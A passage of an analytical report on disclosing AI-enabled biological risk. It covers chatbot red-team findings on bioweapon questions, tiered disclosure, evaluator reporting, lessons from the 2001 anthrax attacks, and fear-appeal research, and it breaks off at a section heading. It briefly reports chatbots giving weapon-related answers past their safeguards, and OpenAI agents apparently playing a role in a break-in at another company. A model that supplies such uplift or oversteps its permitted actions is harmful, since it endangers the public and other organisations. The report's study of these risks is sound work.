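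A rule that lets any reviewer block a release creates the opposite problem. If the public needs a detail, and each of ten reviewers independently has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it too dangerous, the chance that at least one vetoes it is about 65%. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, and give United Nations Security Council vetoes as an example.

Review also adds a risk that the arithmetic doesn't include, because each reviewer has to see the detail and could leak it. Sometimes the dispute is over whether to share the information. For people who can't safely consult anyone, Bostrom and colleagues suggest imagining how everyone able to act would vote, and following that result. They also suggest requiring a larger expected benefit before acting alone. In one version of their model, when four people are able to act, each should go ahead only if the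 benefit looks at least as large as the typical error in such estimates.

Any panel's power depends on when it acts and who belongs to it. The biosecurity board could not take back what Fouchier had told a conference, and it had no power over a foreign laboratory. By 2003 more than 20 scientific journals had agreed to screen papers for dangerous content, but an author refused by one journal can try another. Editors also have conflicting duties. Under the principles in *Dual dual-use research of concern*, they should publish enough detail for others to repeat an experiment, and modify or refuse a paper if its potential harm outweighs its benefit. They could not do both for the bird flu papers. Collective restraint has worked when it came early. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and the pause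 held until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California, the following February.

The case against deferring to the group is serious. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most of the people with access to those documents would presumably have voted to keep them secret. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether their principle would have done more good than harm in the past. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses that concession against them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may be more likely to remember the rebels who turned out to be right than those who did damage. They also suggest that the imagined vote could include outsiders who would be affected, many of whom would have backed Ellsberg.

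Warnings about AI rarely force this choice. Ellsberg exposed what a government knew and had hidden, and citizens could use that information to judge the government. An employee who believes an AI company has ignored alarming test results can likewise expose that without repeating the model's answers that made the results alarming. So there is a strong case for deferring to others about whether to publish a dangerous technical detail, but a much weaker one for deferring to them about whether the public may know that a danger exists.

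### Three recent disclosures

For an April 2026 investigation, reprinted in The Star, the New York Times collected more than a dozen conversations in which chatbots had answered questions about biological weapons. One account came from David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company had hired to test its chatbot. The newspaper withheld the name of the germ involved and other specifics at his request. Relman would not name the chatbot because he had a confidentiality agreement with the company. Kevin Esvelt gave the newspaper some of his transcripts but thought others were too dangerous to share.

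Leaving the germ's name out of a warning protects the public, while leaving out the chatbot's name mainly protects the company, although it also keeps an attacker from learning which product to try. Readers could not tell whether the company had fixed the problem. They had only Relman's opinion that the safeguards it added were insufficient.

The newspaper still linked particular answers to the chatbots of three named companies, quoted from some of them, summarised several of the ideas and described weaknesses in the safeguards. It also showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. One of them, Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins, said some of the strategies were "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, who once worked in a high-security laboratory, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan. These verdicts support the warning better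 than the summaries do, because most readers can't judge whether an idea would work. The article would have lost little by leaving out more of the ideas.

The companies disputed that the answers were dangerous. Google said its own biologists had found only public, harmless information in the chats. OpenAI said that one example did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm", and an Anthropic safety leader distinguished plausible text from what a person would need to act. Even experts can't settle this argument about uplift from transcripts alone.

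A 2025 paper in *Science* described a fixable weakness in the software that synthetic DNA companies use to screen orders for sequences linked to toxins and germs. The researchers found that AI tools could design variants that the software missed. They proposed a fix and published the finding, but left the sensitive data and code out of the public version. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, an independent non-profit, handles requests to see them. The bird flu board wanted a similar arrangement in 2012 but could not find anyone to run it.

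Zhang and colleagues had no software to patch before they published their study of novices using chatbots. They argued that withholding the result would obscure a fast-changing risk and delay the rules, training and access controls needed to deal with it. They wanted biosecurity specialists to have the evidence before such capabilities became widespread. Publishing only combined results was sensible, because policymakers need to know how much better the novices did but don't need the answers. Their explanation doesn't mention any outside body that weighed the decision, so it doesn't show whether others with similar results would have agreed.

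The law sometimes determines what an author can publish. Bengio and colleagues warn that researchers who study AI assistance with weapons, or who publish the results, could inadvertently break national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. This legal risk is greatest for real-world uplift studies. Governments also classify much of the relevant data, especially on how states use AI, and some evaluators withhold their results entirely because they are sensitive.

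### Different versions for different readers

The arrangement for the DNA-screening data is an example of tiered disclosure, in which different audiences get different amounts of detail and only vetted readers see the full version. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts at a 22-person workshop favoured the same approach for models of AI risk. They would share the broad insights widely and keep detailed scenarios and figures for trusted technical bodies. Some also suggested that a risk model's structure, meaning which steps lead to harm and how they depend on each other, is often more useful to others than the exact numbers, and less sensitive.

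Tiered disclosure avoids the choice between openness and classification that the bird flu board could not resolve. A DNA supplier can receive the sequences it has to block, a health department can receive the scenario it has to plan for, and the public can learn that the problem exists and who is working on it. The system needs someone to check credentials and keep the files secure for years, and someone to hear appeals from people who are refused access. It also has to protect people who disclose risks. Workshop participants pointed out that a developer or evaluator who discloses an unfixed risk may face legal action or a damaged reputation, and so has a reason to keep quiet. They suggested safe-harbour rules to protect people who disclose in good faith.

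Even when vetted readers get the full details, someone has to decide how much to tell everyone else. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets out four levels of public disclosure. The paper covers independent evaluators who work inside an AI company with about the same access as its employees, and it deals mostly with the company's internal use of AI, but the choices are much the same for biology.

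| What the public learns | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even that a review took place | Exposes no weaknesses or trade secrets, so companies may agree more readily | Puts no public pressure on the company to fix anything |
| That a review took place, with its purpose and dates | Gives some transparency at little risk | Readers may assume that a company under review must be safe |
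| A summary of the scope, access, findings and recommendations | Readers learn the results and what limited the evaluators | Readers can't examine the evidence behind the findings |
| A detailed report with methods and evidence | Outsiders can find gaps and separate firm conclusions from tentative ones | Carries the greatest risk of exposing something sensitive |

Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed report at least every three months. The company could redact sensitive information, but not findings that merely make it look bad. The evaluators would control the text and state whether any redaction affects their conclusions. Practice in 2026 fell short of these recommendations. When the evaluators METR and Redwood Research investigated the role of OpenAI's agents in a break-in at another company, OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description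 of the work. A broader METR report on several developers omitted some supporting context without marking each omission.

The public and private versions of a biological assessment would need to differ more, because the evidence may include the dangerous answers themselves. But the public version could still describe the method in detail, including how many people were tested, what they were allowed to use, who graded their work and how often they failed. These details are of little use to an attacker, and they are most of what a sceptic would want to know.

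### Evidence that readers cannot check

Readers have good reason to distrust evidence they are not allowed to see. A company that calls its model too dangerous to describe in full is also advertising how capable the model is. An official who withholds a study might be hiding its weaknesses or the government's failure to act on it. Experts who have seen all the evidence can still be wrong, as the toxin case showed, and their mistakes can last longer when fewer people see that evidence. If a company says little, people may instead conclude that it is concealing something worse.

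One reply is that much of the evidence, such as a test's methods and failure rates, doesn't need to be secret. Another is that independent people can check the rest and report what they found. The New York Times did this with its seven experts, so readers didn't have to rely only on the scientists who had supplied the transcripts. Such a check is worth more if the reviewers choose what to look at, have no financial interest in the result and can publish their disagreements. Few people in AI and biology meet these conditions. Relman was working for a company when he ran his tests, and Esvelt has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI. The newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright, as it told its readers.

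Authors can also say what they have left out. A statement such as "We have left out the name of the germ, which seven reviewers have seen" gives readers something to question, whereas an undisclosed omission looks like concealment if it comes to light later. Once the people responsible have fixed a weakness, there is less reason to hide it, and authors can release some of what they withheld so that others can test the original claim.

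None of this will satisfy someone who distrusts every available reviewer, and reviewers who see the same files can make the same mistake. If nobody independent has checked the hidden evidence, the author should present the conclusion as the opinion of those who have seen it, and shouldn't ask the public to accept burdensome measures based on that evidence alone.

### Questions to ask of each detail

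An editor or developer can ask the following questions about each detail in a draft, in order. If the answer to the first is clearly "no", the others are unnecessary.

1. Would readers understand the danger less well, or act differently, without this detail? If not, leave it out. Most readers of the New York Times investigation had no use for the name of Relman's germ.
2. Is it legal to publish? For research on weapons, ask a lawyer before starting the work, since carrying out the study may itself break the law.
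3. Who could misuse it, and what would they still lack? A detail that supplies the hardest missing piece is worse than one that leaves all the difficult work to be done.
4. How much does it add to what that person could easily find? A fact in a specialist journal is public, but a headline saves an unskilled reader the work of finding it and realising that it matters.
5. Who needs it for protection, and can the author reach them privately? If a dozen DNA suppliers need a list, send it to the suppliers.
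6. Can someone fix the weakness first? If so, tell them, agree on a date and publish afterwards.
7. Would a vaguer version support the claim equally well? "A germ that infects people" may be enough.
8. Who else has this detail, and have they chosen not to release it? If they have, find out why before overruling them, or imagine their reasons if asking would spread the information further.
9. Has someone who saw the full version, and who gains nothing from the answer, agreed with the decision?
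10. What should the text say about the omission? Tell readers what kind of detail is missing, who has checked it and whether it would change the conclusion.

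## What did the 2001 anthrax attacks show about informing people?

In autumn 2001 American officials had to explain a biological attack to the people it endangered while it was still going on. They assured postal workers that sealed mail would not give them the deadliest form of anthrax. The officials were wrong. Two workers died, and many of their colleagues distrusted later advice, including advice about medicine. Researchers have since questioned the officials, the workers, and Senate staff exposed to the same letter as the workers. Their findings show in detail how officials lost people's trust during an attack, but are less useful for planning a warning before one.

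### The letters and the official statements

The most detailed account of what officials told postal workers is GAO's *U.S. Postal Service* (2004). GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, studied five mail centres. It interviewed managers, union representatives and health officials, and watched videotapes of meetings with staff. Many of the people involved kept no record of what they said or when, so parts of the account rely on memories up to three years old.

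Someone mailed at least four letters containing anthrax spores. One went to NBC and one to the New York Post in September, and two went to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy in October. Investigators suspected that others had gone to media companies in Florida and New York, but never found them. The letters to the senators passed through two large mail centres, Trenton in New Jersey and Brentwood in Washington.

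Twenty-two people fell ill. Eleven had skin anthrax, which is readily treatable. The other eleven had inhalation anthrax, and five of them died: a photo editor in Florida, two Brentwood workers, a hospital worker in New York and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut. Nine of the 22 worked for the Postal Service. The table combines GAO's dates with the chronology in Trust for America's Health's *Remembering 9/11 and Anthrax* (2011).

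| Date in 2001 | What happened | What officials said or offered |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 October | The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) confirmed inhalation anthrax in the photo editor, who died the next day | Florida and federal health officials announced the diagnosis |
| 10–12 October | New York City announced a skin case at NBC; Daschle's letter passed through Brentwood unnoticed | The Postal Service taught workers nationwide to recognise skin anthrax and said it would provide gloves and masks |
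| 15 October | A Senate aide opened Daschle's letter | New Jersey's state epidemiologist told Trenton workers that their chance of catching anthrax from an unopened envelope was "infinitesimal" |
| 18 October | CDC confirmed skin anthrax in a New Jersey letter carrier, and the Postal Service closed Trenton | The Postmaster General assured Brentwood workers that they were not at risk of inhalation anthrax |
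| 21–22 October | CDC confirmed inhalation anthrax in a Brentwood worker, the Postal Service closed the mail-processing floor and then the offices, and two other workers died | Health officials began giving Brentwood workers antibiotics |
| 30 October–21 November | CDC confirmed the cases in the New York hospital worker and the Connecticut woman | Health officials offered antibiotics to Connecticut postal workers |
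| December | Exposed people were finishing 60 days of antibiotics | CDC offered 40 more days, with or without a vaccine |

### Why officials thought sealed mail was safe

CDC advised the Postal Service that the risk to its workers was minimal and that the mail centres could stay open. No postal worker had fallen ill after the earlier letters to Florida and New York. The recovered letters had arrived taped shut, which suggested that only the people who opened them were in danger. Published research also implied that too few spores would escape from a sealed envelope to cause inhalation anthrax. CDC thought that a worker might at worst catch the skin form, and that gloves would prevent it.

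When GAO's draft called this reasoning "assumptions", CDC objected that it had drawn inferences from experience and the best available science. Each step was reasonable, but the experience came from natural outbreaks, in which the first few cases are usually a good guide to the rest. An attacker can do something different with the next letter. CDC later accepted this, and one of its officials told Congress in 2002 that the agency "clearly did not know what we did not know".

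The error did more damage because officials expressed no doubt. "Infinitesimal" sounds like a measurement, but nobody had measured anything. Officials also reassured people by their behaviour. The Postmaster General held his press conference inside Brentwood, and no official there wore protective clothing. On 20 October the plant manager toured the building with a CDC doctor who also wore none, and took this as a sign that the building was safe. CDC confirmed the first Brentwood case the next day. Health officials later advised even the speakers at the press conference to take antibiotics.

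Some people already had information that might have changed the advice. Brentwood's workers knew that the sorting machines routinely damaged envelopes, according to *2001 Anthrax Letters*, a 2016 case study by the Center for Health Security, which is now part of Johns Hopkins University. An Army laboratory had also been examining the powder from Daschle's letter for the FBI, and CDC asked for some of the results on 19 October. The FBI says it passed them on three days later, while CDC's liaison says it took five, but Brentwood had closed before either date.

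Local officials were worse off. GAO's *Bioterrorism* (2003), an earlier review based on interviews with officials in all six affected areas, found that some could not get details from the FBI because they lacked security clearances. Washington's health director first read an important description of the powder in a newspaper. Tiered disclosure fails if nobody has vetted the people who must act on the details. Secrecy also delayed the lessons, because the Defense Department held back an evaluation of the response for fear that terrorists would use it, according to California Healthline's *Defense Department Releases Report on 2001 Anthrax Attacks Two Years After Completion*.

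Officials in Palm Beach County, where the photo editor fell ill, acted before they were certain. On 3 October, a day before laboratories confirmed his illness, investigators asked his co-workers, through their employer, to report symptoms, according to *First Case of Bioterrorism-Related Inhalational Anthrax in the United States*. On 12 October, three days before tests found spores at any post office, the county offered antibiotics to the postal workers most likely to have handled his employer's mail. New Jersey's epidemiologist learned of this from a CDC journal a year later. He told GAO that if he had known earlier, the state would very likely have tested Trenton at once.

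GAO concluded that agencies should err on the side of caution when lives may be at risk. The Palm Beach health director went further and said that the only danger in acting early was criticism for wasting public money. But antibiotics have side effects, and false alarms disrupt people's work. In November 2003 the Postal Service closed 11 buildings after a preliminary test at a Navy mail centre, and reopened them within two days when further tests found nothing. Such a closure is a minor disruption compared with another Brentwood, but closures every month would be a more serious one.

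### Brentwood and the Senate

The same letter endangered Brentwood workers and Senate staff, but officials treated the two groups differently. People in and around Daschle's office got nasal swabs and antibiotics the day an aide opened the letter, and the authorities began closing the building the next morning. Brentwood workers kept sorting mail for nine days after the letter passed through.

For *In Their Own Words* (2005), Blanchard, Haywood and colleagues held focus groups with 36 Brentwood workers and seven Senate employees. Of the Brentwood participants, 97% were African American and 19% had impaired hearing, while five of the seven Senate participants were white. Both groups had lost trust in public health agencies. Brentwood workers believed officials had treated them unfairly because of their race and class, while Senate staff complained of inconsistent and disorganised messages.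 Roll Call's *Staffers Critical of Anthrax Response* (2005) quotes one participant who left every meeting "more confused" than when they went in.

GAO attributed the unequal response to circumstances. The Senate had a visible powder that tests quickly identified, while nobody had seen any powder at Brentwood. Different people also made the decisions, since Congress has its own physician and the Postal Service relied on CDC. This explains the delay without suggesting that anyone valued postal workers' lives less. But officials knew within days that the letter had come through the mail, so workers could reasonably ask why only the people at the end of its route were getting medicine, a decision that rested on CDC's mistaken belief about sealed envelopes.

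Two medical decisions made the difference look worse. Investigators used nasal swabs to map where spores had spread, but the swabs could not show whether a particular person was ill or safe. A Postal Service bulletin wrongly suggested that the swabs could diagnose anthrax. The Postal Service corrected it, but news reports kept calling the swab a test, and many workers wanted the test that Senate staff had received. Health officials often agreed to swab people simply to calm them.

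Officials withheld many people's swab results because a negative result could have given false comfort. This concern was medically sound. Dewan, Fry and colleagues (2002) report in *Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak among Postal Workers, Washington, D.C., 2001* that every swab they took from workers came back negative, in a building where four people had caught the disease. But officials explained their decision badly, and some people concluded that they were subjects in an experiment.

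The other decision was to change the drug. Senate staff received ciprofloxacin, which news reports had described as the best treatment. On 18 October CDC began recommending doxycycline instead. It worked equally well against this strain, cost less and had fewer side effects, and CDC feared that mass use of ciprofloxacin would breed resistant bacteria. Brentwood workers started treatment three days later, and many believed they were getting a cheap substitute. One local official told GAO it was important to explain that places that had started with ciprofloxacin were switching too.

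The two groups also got their information from different sources. Senate staff could go to the Capitol physician's office, which already provided their routine care and gave them consistent and helpful information, according to Relias Media's *Postal workers lost trust in fed response to anthrax*. Postal workers met one federal official after another, and few had time for questions. They got most of their information from the news, which they considered accurate. The Center for Health Security adds that CDC teams wore biohazard suits to collect samples at Brentwood while people were still working there, which is unlikely to have reassured workers who had no suits.

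### The vaccine offer

About 10,000 people received the 60-day course of antibiotics. CDC worried that some spores might survive in the lungs for longer, so in December it offered 40 more days of antibiotics to people who had been highly exposed or had not finished the course. They could also get three doses of anthrax vaccine over four weeks.

The Food and Drug Administration had approved the vaccine only for people not yet exposed, so CDC had to offer it under the rules for an investigational drug. Anyone who accepted had to sign a consent form and agree to follow-up. Many people believed that signing meant giving up their right to compensation. Officials did not know how the benefits compared with the side effects, and took no clear position on whether people should accept. The postal union and the health departments of New Jersey and Washington objected to the plan.

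Sandra Quinn and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh later interviewed 65 postal workers in Trenton, New York and Washington, individually and in focus groups. *Revisiting the anthrax attacks* (2009) reports that the workers' reactions were partly shaped by fear of being "guinea pigs", disagreement among health agencies, advice from their own doctors, conflicting news reports and a belief that they were unlikely to fall ill.

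The Center for Health Security says that the Tuskegee study and similar cases led some postal workers to believe that CDC was using the attacks to experiment on people. In the Tuskegee study, which ended in 1972, the US Public Health Service left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to observe the disease. A form describing the vaccine as investigational would have seemed to confirm the workers' suspicion, even though the form existed to protect them.

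The Center for Health Security puts uptake at 38% among Senate staff but only 2% among affected media and postal workers. Quinn and colleagues report 11.5% among postal workers, but they counted only those who had already agreed to the extra 40 days of antibiotics and so were more willing than most to accept treatment.

The 36-point difference doesn't measure distrust alone, because the groups differed in other ways. Federal officials discussed the vaccine directly with Senate staff but reached everyone else through state officials, the Postal Service and the union, each of which vetted the information and delayed it. The 2% figure also combines postal workers with media workers, who did not have the postal workers' grievance over Brentwood. Most Senate staff also declined the vaccine, even though they had a trusted doctor close by.

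Refusing the vaccine was not obviously a mistake, either, because nobody knew whether it helped after exposure. GAO still counted 22 cases three years later, so none of the people who declined it is known to have fallen ill. Distrust did no measurable harm here, but with a contagious disease and a proven vaccine, the same refusals could have led to deaths.

People were much more willing to take antibiotics. Local health departments supplied full 60-day courses to nearly 1,900 of Brentwood's 2,400 employees, though that figure doesn't show how many finished them. Williams, Noviello and colleagues (2002), in *Anthrax Postexposure Prophylaxis in Postal Workers, Connecticut, 2001*, surveyed 100 randomly chosen workers within 20 days of the first doses. Ninety-four had obtained antibiotics, 68 had started them and 21 of those had stopped, so only half of the people with pills were still taking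 them. Those who had stopped or never started mentioned side effects, disbelief that they had been exposed, and early tests that had found no anthrax in the building. Later tests did find it, but some workers were once again still relying on the early negative result.

In New Jersey, workers' first difficulty was getting antibiotics. The day after the Trenton postal facility closed, state health officials recommended that its workers ask their own doctors about the drugs, but it was late on a Friday afternoon and few doctors could be reached. GAO reports that the local mayor disagreed and arranged for a hospital to start treating the workers immediately. In *Epidemiologic Investigations of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, New Jersey, 2001*, Greene, Reefhuis and colleagues (2002) counted six cases of anthrax in the state, four of them among Trenton's employees. All six patients survived.

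### Agencies, doctors and reporters

Sound advice often failed to reach the people who needed it. Doctors who had never seen anthrax were afraid of missing a case, and hospitals in one area saw an influx of patients with flu-like symptoms every day. CDC published guidance in a weekly bulletin and on a website that crashed several times, and many private doctors had no e-mail. One state found it had no way to contact its dermatologists, the specialists most likely to see skin anthrax. On the day CDC confirmed the first Brentwood case, hospital staff judged another worker's chest X-ray normal and sent him home. He died the next day, and nobody can say whether faster guidance would have saved him.

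A small error could also spread further than the correct information. The Center for Health Security describes a meeting with New Jersey postal workers at which a local health official, standing in for a state official whom the governor had called away, mentioned two "suspect" cases. In fact, the two people had positive nasal swabs but no symptoms and no positive diagnostic test. Reporters couldn't reach the state health department to check, a local newspaper ran the story, and CNN repeated it. O'Neill, Calia and colleagues, in *Miscommunication during the Anthrax Attacks*, traced false reports of infection in one New Jersey town step by step and blamed the way the agencies were organised rather than one person's mistake.

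The usual remedy for this kind of confusion is to have a single spokesperson or a central office that approves every statement. In *Facilitation of Risk Communication During the Anthrax Attacks of 2001*, Chess and Clarke (2007) studied four places in New Jersey that had different experiences of the crisis. Where professionals in different agencies already trusted each other, they shared information more easily and handled scares over white powder better. Such central control could have prevented the improvising that made this possible. Four places in one state are too few to show how much control is best, but the finding fits what happened at the FBI, where a CDC liaison worked inside headquarters and still disagreed with the FBI about when he had received the results.

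Agencies that look at the same evidence may honestly disagree, as they did over the vaccine. The Center for Health Security recommends that they explain why they disagree rather than speak "with one voice". This treats the public as able to follow an argument, and it avoids the embarrassment of a united position that agencies later have to abandon.

Journalists supplied some of the missing information but also added to the confusion. Kristen Alley Swain, a journalism researcher at the University of Mississippi, analysed 833 stories from newspapers, the Associated Press, National Public Radio and four television networks. Speculation, unnamed sources and expressions of outrage were common, while specific advice and comparisons with other risks were rare. *Delivering the Scary News* (2012), her study of 457 newspaper stories, found that more contained outrage than explained the risk. Stories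 that used more sources were less likely to give vague advice.

These counts cover what reporters wrote and don't measure what readers believed. They also can't show whether reporters made official statements less accurate or repeated them faithfully, because that would require comparing each story with the statement behind it. A reporter who accurately quoted officials on the most important point, the safety of sealed mail, would have misled readers.

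### Which causes of distrust have the best evidence?

Evaluators blame the distrust on changing advice, unequal treatment, poor communication channels, earlier injustice and officials' failure to admit uncertainty. The evidence can show which of these problems people complained about, but not how much each contributed to the distrust. Most of it comes from interviews and focus groups held after the outcome was known. The participants came from the groups that suffered most, and people with a grievance may be more likely to take part. The samples are also small. *Concerns of Capitol Hill staff workers after bioterrorism*, by North, Pollio and colleagues, was conducted only three months after the attack, but it too had few participants, with 28 volunteers. The evidence also doesn't show what most Americans, who were in little danger, thought of their officials.

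The evidence is strongest that officials failed to admit uncertainty, because much of it does not depend on people's memories of how they felt. Officials made categorical public statements that events contradicted within days, and CDC later conceded that it had not conveyed its doubts. This continued in December 2001, when CDC did not make clear that its own experts disagreed about how long people should take antibiotics. In October 2003 the Postal Service told former Brentwood workers that the cleaned building was "100 percent free of anthrax contamination", which no test could establish, and it had to send a correction.

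Officials sometimes said nothing because they were uncertain. In December 2001 the Postal Service received spore counts for its mail centre in Wallingford, Connecticut. A union leader asked for them twice, but the Postal Service withheld them for nine months, partly because it did not know what they meant for workers' health. It could have released the counts and explained that uncertainty. The federal workplace safety agency warned the Postal Service that failing to communicate about such matters "can lead to fear and mistrust".

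Brentwood workers themselves gave unequal treatment as the explanation, and they had in fact waited longer than Senate staff. The change of drug was a misunderstanding, but after that wait they had little reason to give officials the benefit of the doubt. GAO's 2003 review found that people more widely compared what officials did in different places and at different times, and questioned whether it was fair.

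Earlier injustice seems to have shaped how people interpreted these events more than it caused distrust by itself. For Black workers, that history included the Tuskegee syphilis study. Postal workers of all backgrounds also had decades of bad relations with management and routinely searched its statements for hidden motives. The Palm Beach health director said she had never seen so much anger at management as among Florida's postal workers, although her county had acted early. Almost all of the Brentwood participants in the study by Blanchard and colleagues were African American, and all worked for the Postal Service, so its results can't be used to separate the effects of the two histories.

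The Senate group is a rough test of how changing and inconsistent advice affects trust. Its members received prompt treatment from doctors they knew, and nobody had told them they were safe, but they still lost trust and blamed confusing messages. Inconsistency may therefore be enough to damage trust without any unfairness, though seven people are too few to establish this. Changing the advice was often right, as when officials switched drugs, but they lacked a convincing explanation at the time. The case study recommends saying from the start that guidance will change.

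Poor communication channels made every other problem worse, but there is little evidence that they caused distrust by themselves. Workers with impaired hearing needed information in a form they could use, and Blanchard and colleagues recommend special attention to people in that position. But even a perfect channel would not have corrected the false assurance about sealed mail, and would have delivered it more efficiently. Who was speaking also mattered. The National Academies' *Reopening Public Facilities After a Biological Attack* (2005) compares four clean-ups, each under different control, and finds that people's confidence in official statements about safety varied among them.

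The most plausible account combines several of these causes. Officials gave an assurance they could not support, which left one group unprotected for longer than another. The neglected group already had an explanation from past experience, and each later change of advice seemed to confirm it. Admitting their doubts on 15 October might have helped officials prevent much of this, but recollections can't prove it. Only experiments can test whether admitting uncertainty makes people trust a speaker more.

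### What carries over to a warning about AI

The figures on antibiotics and vaccines don't show how people would respond to a warning that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. They cover people who had good reason to think they might have inhaled spores and were deciding whether to take a specific treatment. With a warning about AI, there is no patient, contaminated building or pill to hand out.

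The most applicable lesson for AI comes from CDC's reasoning error. CDC inferred from the first few letters that later ones would be no more dangerous to postal workers. Someone could similarly argue that AI will not contribute to a biological attack because it has not done so yet, or that newer chatbots do not help novices because a trial of mid-2025 chatbots found no clear benefit. Attackers and tools can both change, which is a reason to doubt such reassurance but not evidence that the danger is large.

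Officials in 2001 sounded too certain when they reassured the public, and people who warn about AI may be tempted to sound too certain of the danger. An overstated warning would probably take longer to disprove. Events disproved the Postmaster General in three days, but a claim that anyone can now make a weapon with a chatbot could go unrefuted for years, because the absence of an attack does not disprove it. People who give such warnings therefore have more need to say how strong the evidence is. When AI developers said in 2025 that they were adding safeguards without definitive proof of the risk, they gave the kind of explanation that CDC had failed to give.

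Assessments of AI will also change, probably faster than advice about anthrax did. A company may say one year that its models give novices little help and announce the next that a new model needs strict controls. People who have not been told to expect this may think the company was hiding something, just as the change of drug made postal workers suspicious. In its first announcement, the company should name the models tested, give the date of the tests and say when the tests will be repeated.

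When no group has been exposed, there is no direct equivalent of the difference in how Brentwood postal workers and Senate staff were treated. The closest parallel is unequal access to information, since DNA suppliers, laboratories and officials may receive details that the public does not. The 2001 evidence suggests that people will notice the difference and supply their own explanation if nobody offers one. That evidence is weaker here because Brentwood workers resented a delay in medical care, which matters far more to people than not seeing a technical report.

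Most of the practical lessons apply before an attack, however likely one is. EHS Today's *RAND Study Reports on Lessons Learned from Anthrax Attacks* (2005) reports that Blanchard and colleagues advised involving people from affected groups and enlisting well-known members to pass on information. Nobody knows yet who those groups would be in an AI-enabled attack, but a health department can find out now whom to call at postal unions, hospital associations and organisations of deaf people. It can also check that its list of local doctors includes dermatologists.

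## When does a frightening message lead to action, and when to denial or despair?

During the 2001 anthrax attacks, officials could offer postal workers antibiotics, but most people who hear a warning about AI-enabled biological risk can take no comparable step to protect themselves. The speaker has to convince them that the danger is real without making it seem hopeless. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1950s in experiments on fear appeals, which are messages that describe a threat to persuade people to act against it. Most of these experiments concern personal health issues such as smoking, HIV and vaccination, so their results may not apply to a danger that a whole society faces.

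### How a listener reacts, step by step

The communication researcher Kim Witte (1992), in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, proposed the extended parallel process model (EPPM) to explain why some fear appeals fail. Her later account for people who write public warnings, *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995), describes how a listener reacts:

1. The listener judges the threat. This includes its severity, or how much harm it would do, and the listener's susceptibility, or how likely the harm is to reach them. If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant, the listener ignores the message and does nothing.
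2. A listener who takes the threat seriously then judges the recommended action. Response efficacy is the belief that the action works, and self-efficacy is the belief that one is able to carry it out.
3. If efficacy outweighs the threat, the listener turns to danger control, which means dealing with the threat itself. If the threat outweighs efficacy, the listener turns to fear control and deals with the fear instead, by avoiding the subject, playing it down or deciding that the speaker is being manipulative.

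Witte's example of a warning that got no response is about radon, a radioactive gas that can build up in houses and cause lung cancer. In 1988 the US government advised 80 million households to test for it. The test was cheap and simple, but most people assumed that their own homes had less radon than average, so they never considered the remedy. People who thought radon was a serious problem in their own home were more likely to test.

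In the EPPM, the perceived threat determines how strongly people react, and perceived efficacy determines whether they try to reduce the danger or manage their fear. Making a message more alarming therefore helps only up to a limit, which Witte calls the critical point. People with almost no confidence in a remedy reach it at once. Those with moderate confidence become more willing to use the remedy as the threat grows, until the threat seems too large for it and they give up. People who are very confident in the remedy never reach that point.

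When a message contains nothing about efficacy, people rely on what they already believe about it. This is less of a problem for a warning about smoking, because nearly everyone knows that quitting helps. But few people know what would stop an AI-enabled biological attack, so a warning that doesn't mention a remedy probably leaves them unaware of any.

### The diagnostic rule

Witte also devised a rule for predicting how an audience will react. Researchers ask people to rate their beliefs about the threat and the recommended action, total each set, and subtract the threat total from the efficacy total. A positive result predicts danger control, and a negative one predicts fear control.

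Suppose a county health department warns that AI could make a biological attack more likely, and asks people to call if they notice an unusual cluster of illness. Hospital nurses have practised making these reports. Local residents have never heard of the phone line and doubt that anyone would act on a call. The two groups find the threat equally serious. The invented scores in this table run from 1 (low) to 7 (high).

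| Belief | Nurses | Residents |
|---|---|---|
| Severity: an attack would do great harm | 6 | 6 |
| Susceptibility: an attack could affect me | 5 | 5 |
| **Threat total** | **11** | **11** |
| Response efficacy: early reports would limit the harm | 6 | 3 |
| Self-efficacy: I could recognise a cluster and report it | 6 | 2 |
| **Efficacy total** | **12** | **5** |
| **Efficacy minus threat** | **+1** | **−6** |

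By this rule, the nurses will look out for clusters and the residents will try not to think about the warning. In the 2003 lecture *The Use of "Fear Appeals" in Public Health Campaigns*, hosted by the University of Pittsburgh, Witte advises that an audience with a positive score can hear more about the threat, as long as the message also covers the remedy, while an audience with a negative score is already too scared and should hear only about the remedy. The nurses have little margin, however, because their score would fall to −1 if a more frightening warning raised their threat total to 13.

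Subtraction is misleading for people who aren't worried. A resident who scores the threat at 2 and efficacy at 14 gets +12, far higher than the nurses, but has no reason to act. The National Cancer Institute's *Perceived Severity* (2020) describes an alternative in which researchers multiply the beliefs, so motivation is zero if any belief is zero. Anyone who uses Witte's rule should therefore first check that the audience believes in the threat.

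It is also unclear whether a 6 for severity is equivalent to a 6 for self-efficacy. Witte dealt with this by standardising the scores, which means measuring how far each person was from the group average. But this puts roughly half of any group on each side of zero, however frightened or confident the group is as a whole. In her two pilot studies, the splits were 20 to 19 and 78 to 67. Standardised scores can show which people in a sample are more likely to avoid a message, but not whether a town as a whole has reached the critical point.

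The pilot studies provide only modest support. In the smaller one, 40 students read a message about preventing AIDS. Those with positive scores viewed condoms more favourably than those with negative scores, but the difference in their intentions to use condoms was not statistically significant. Witte called the results preliminary.

### What four reviews found

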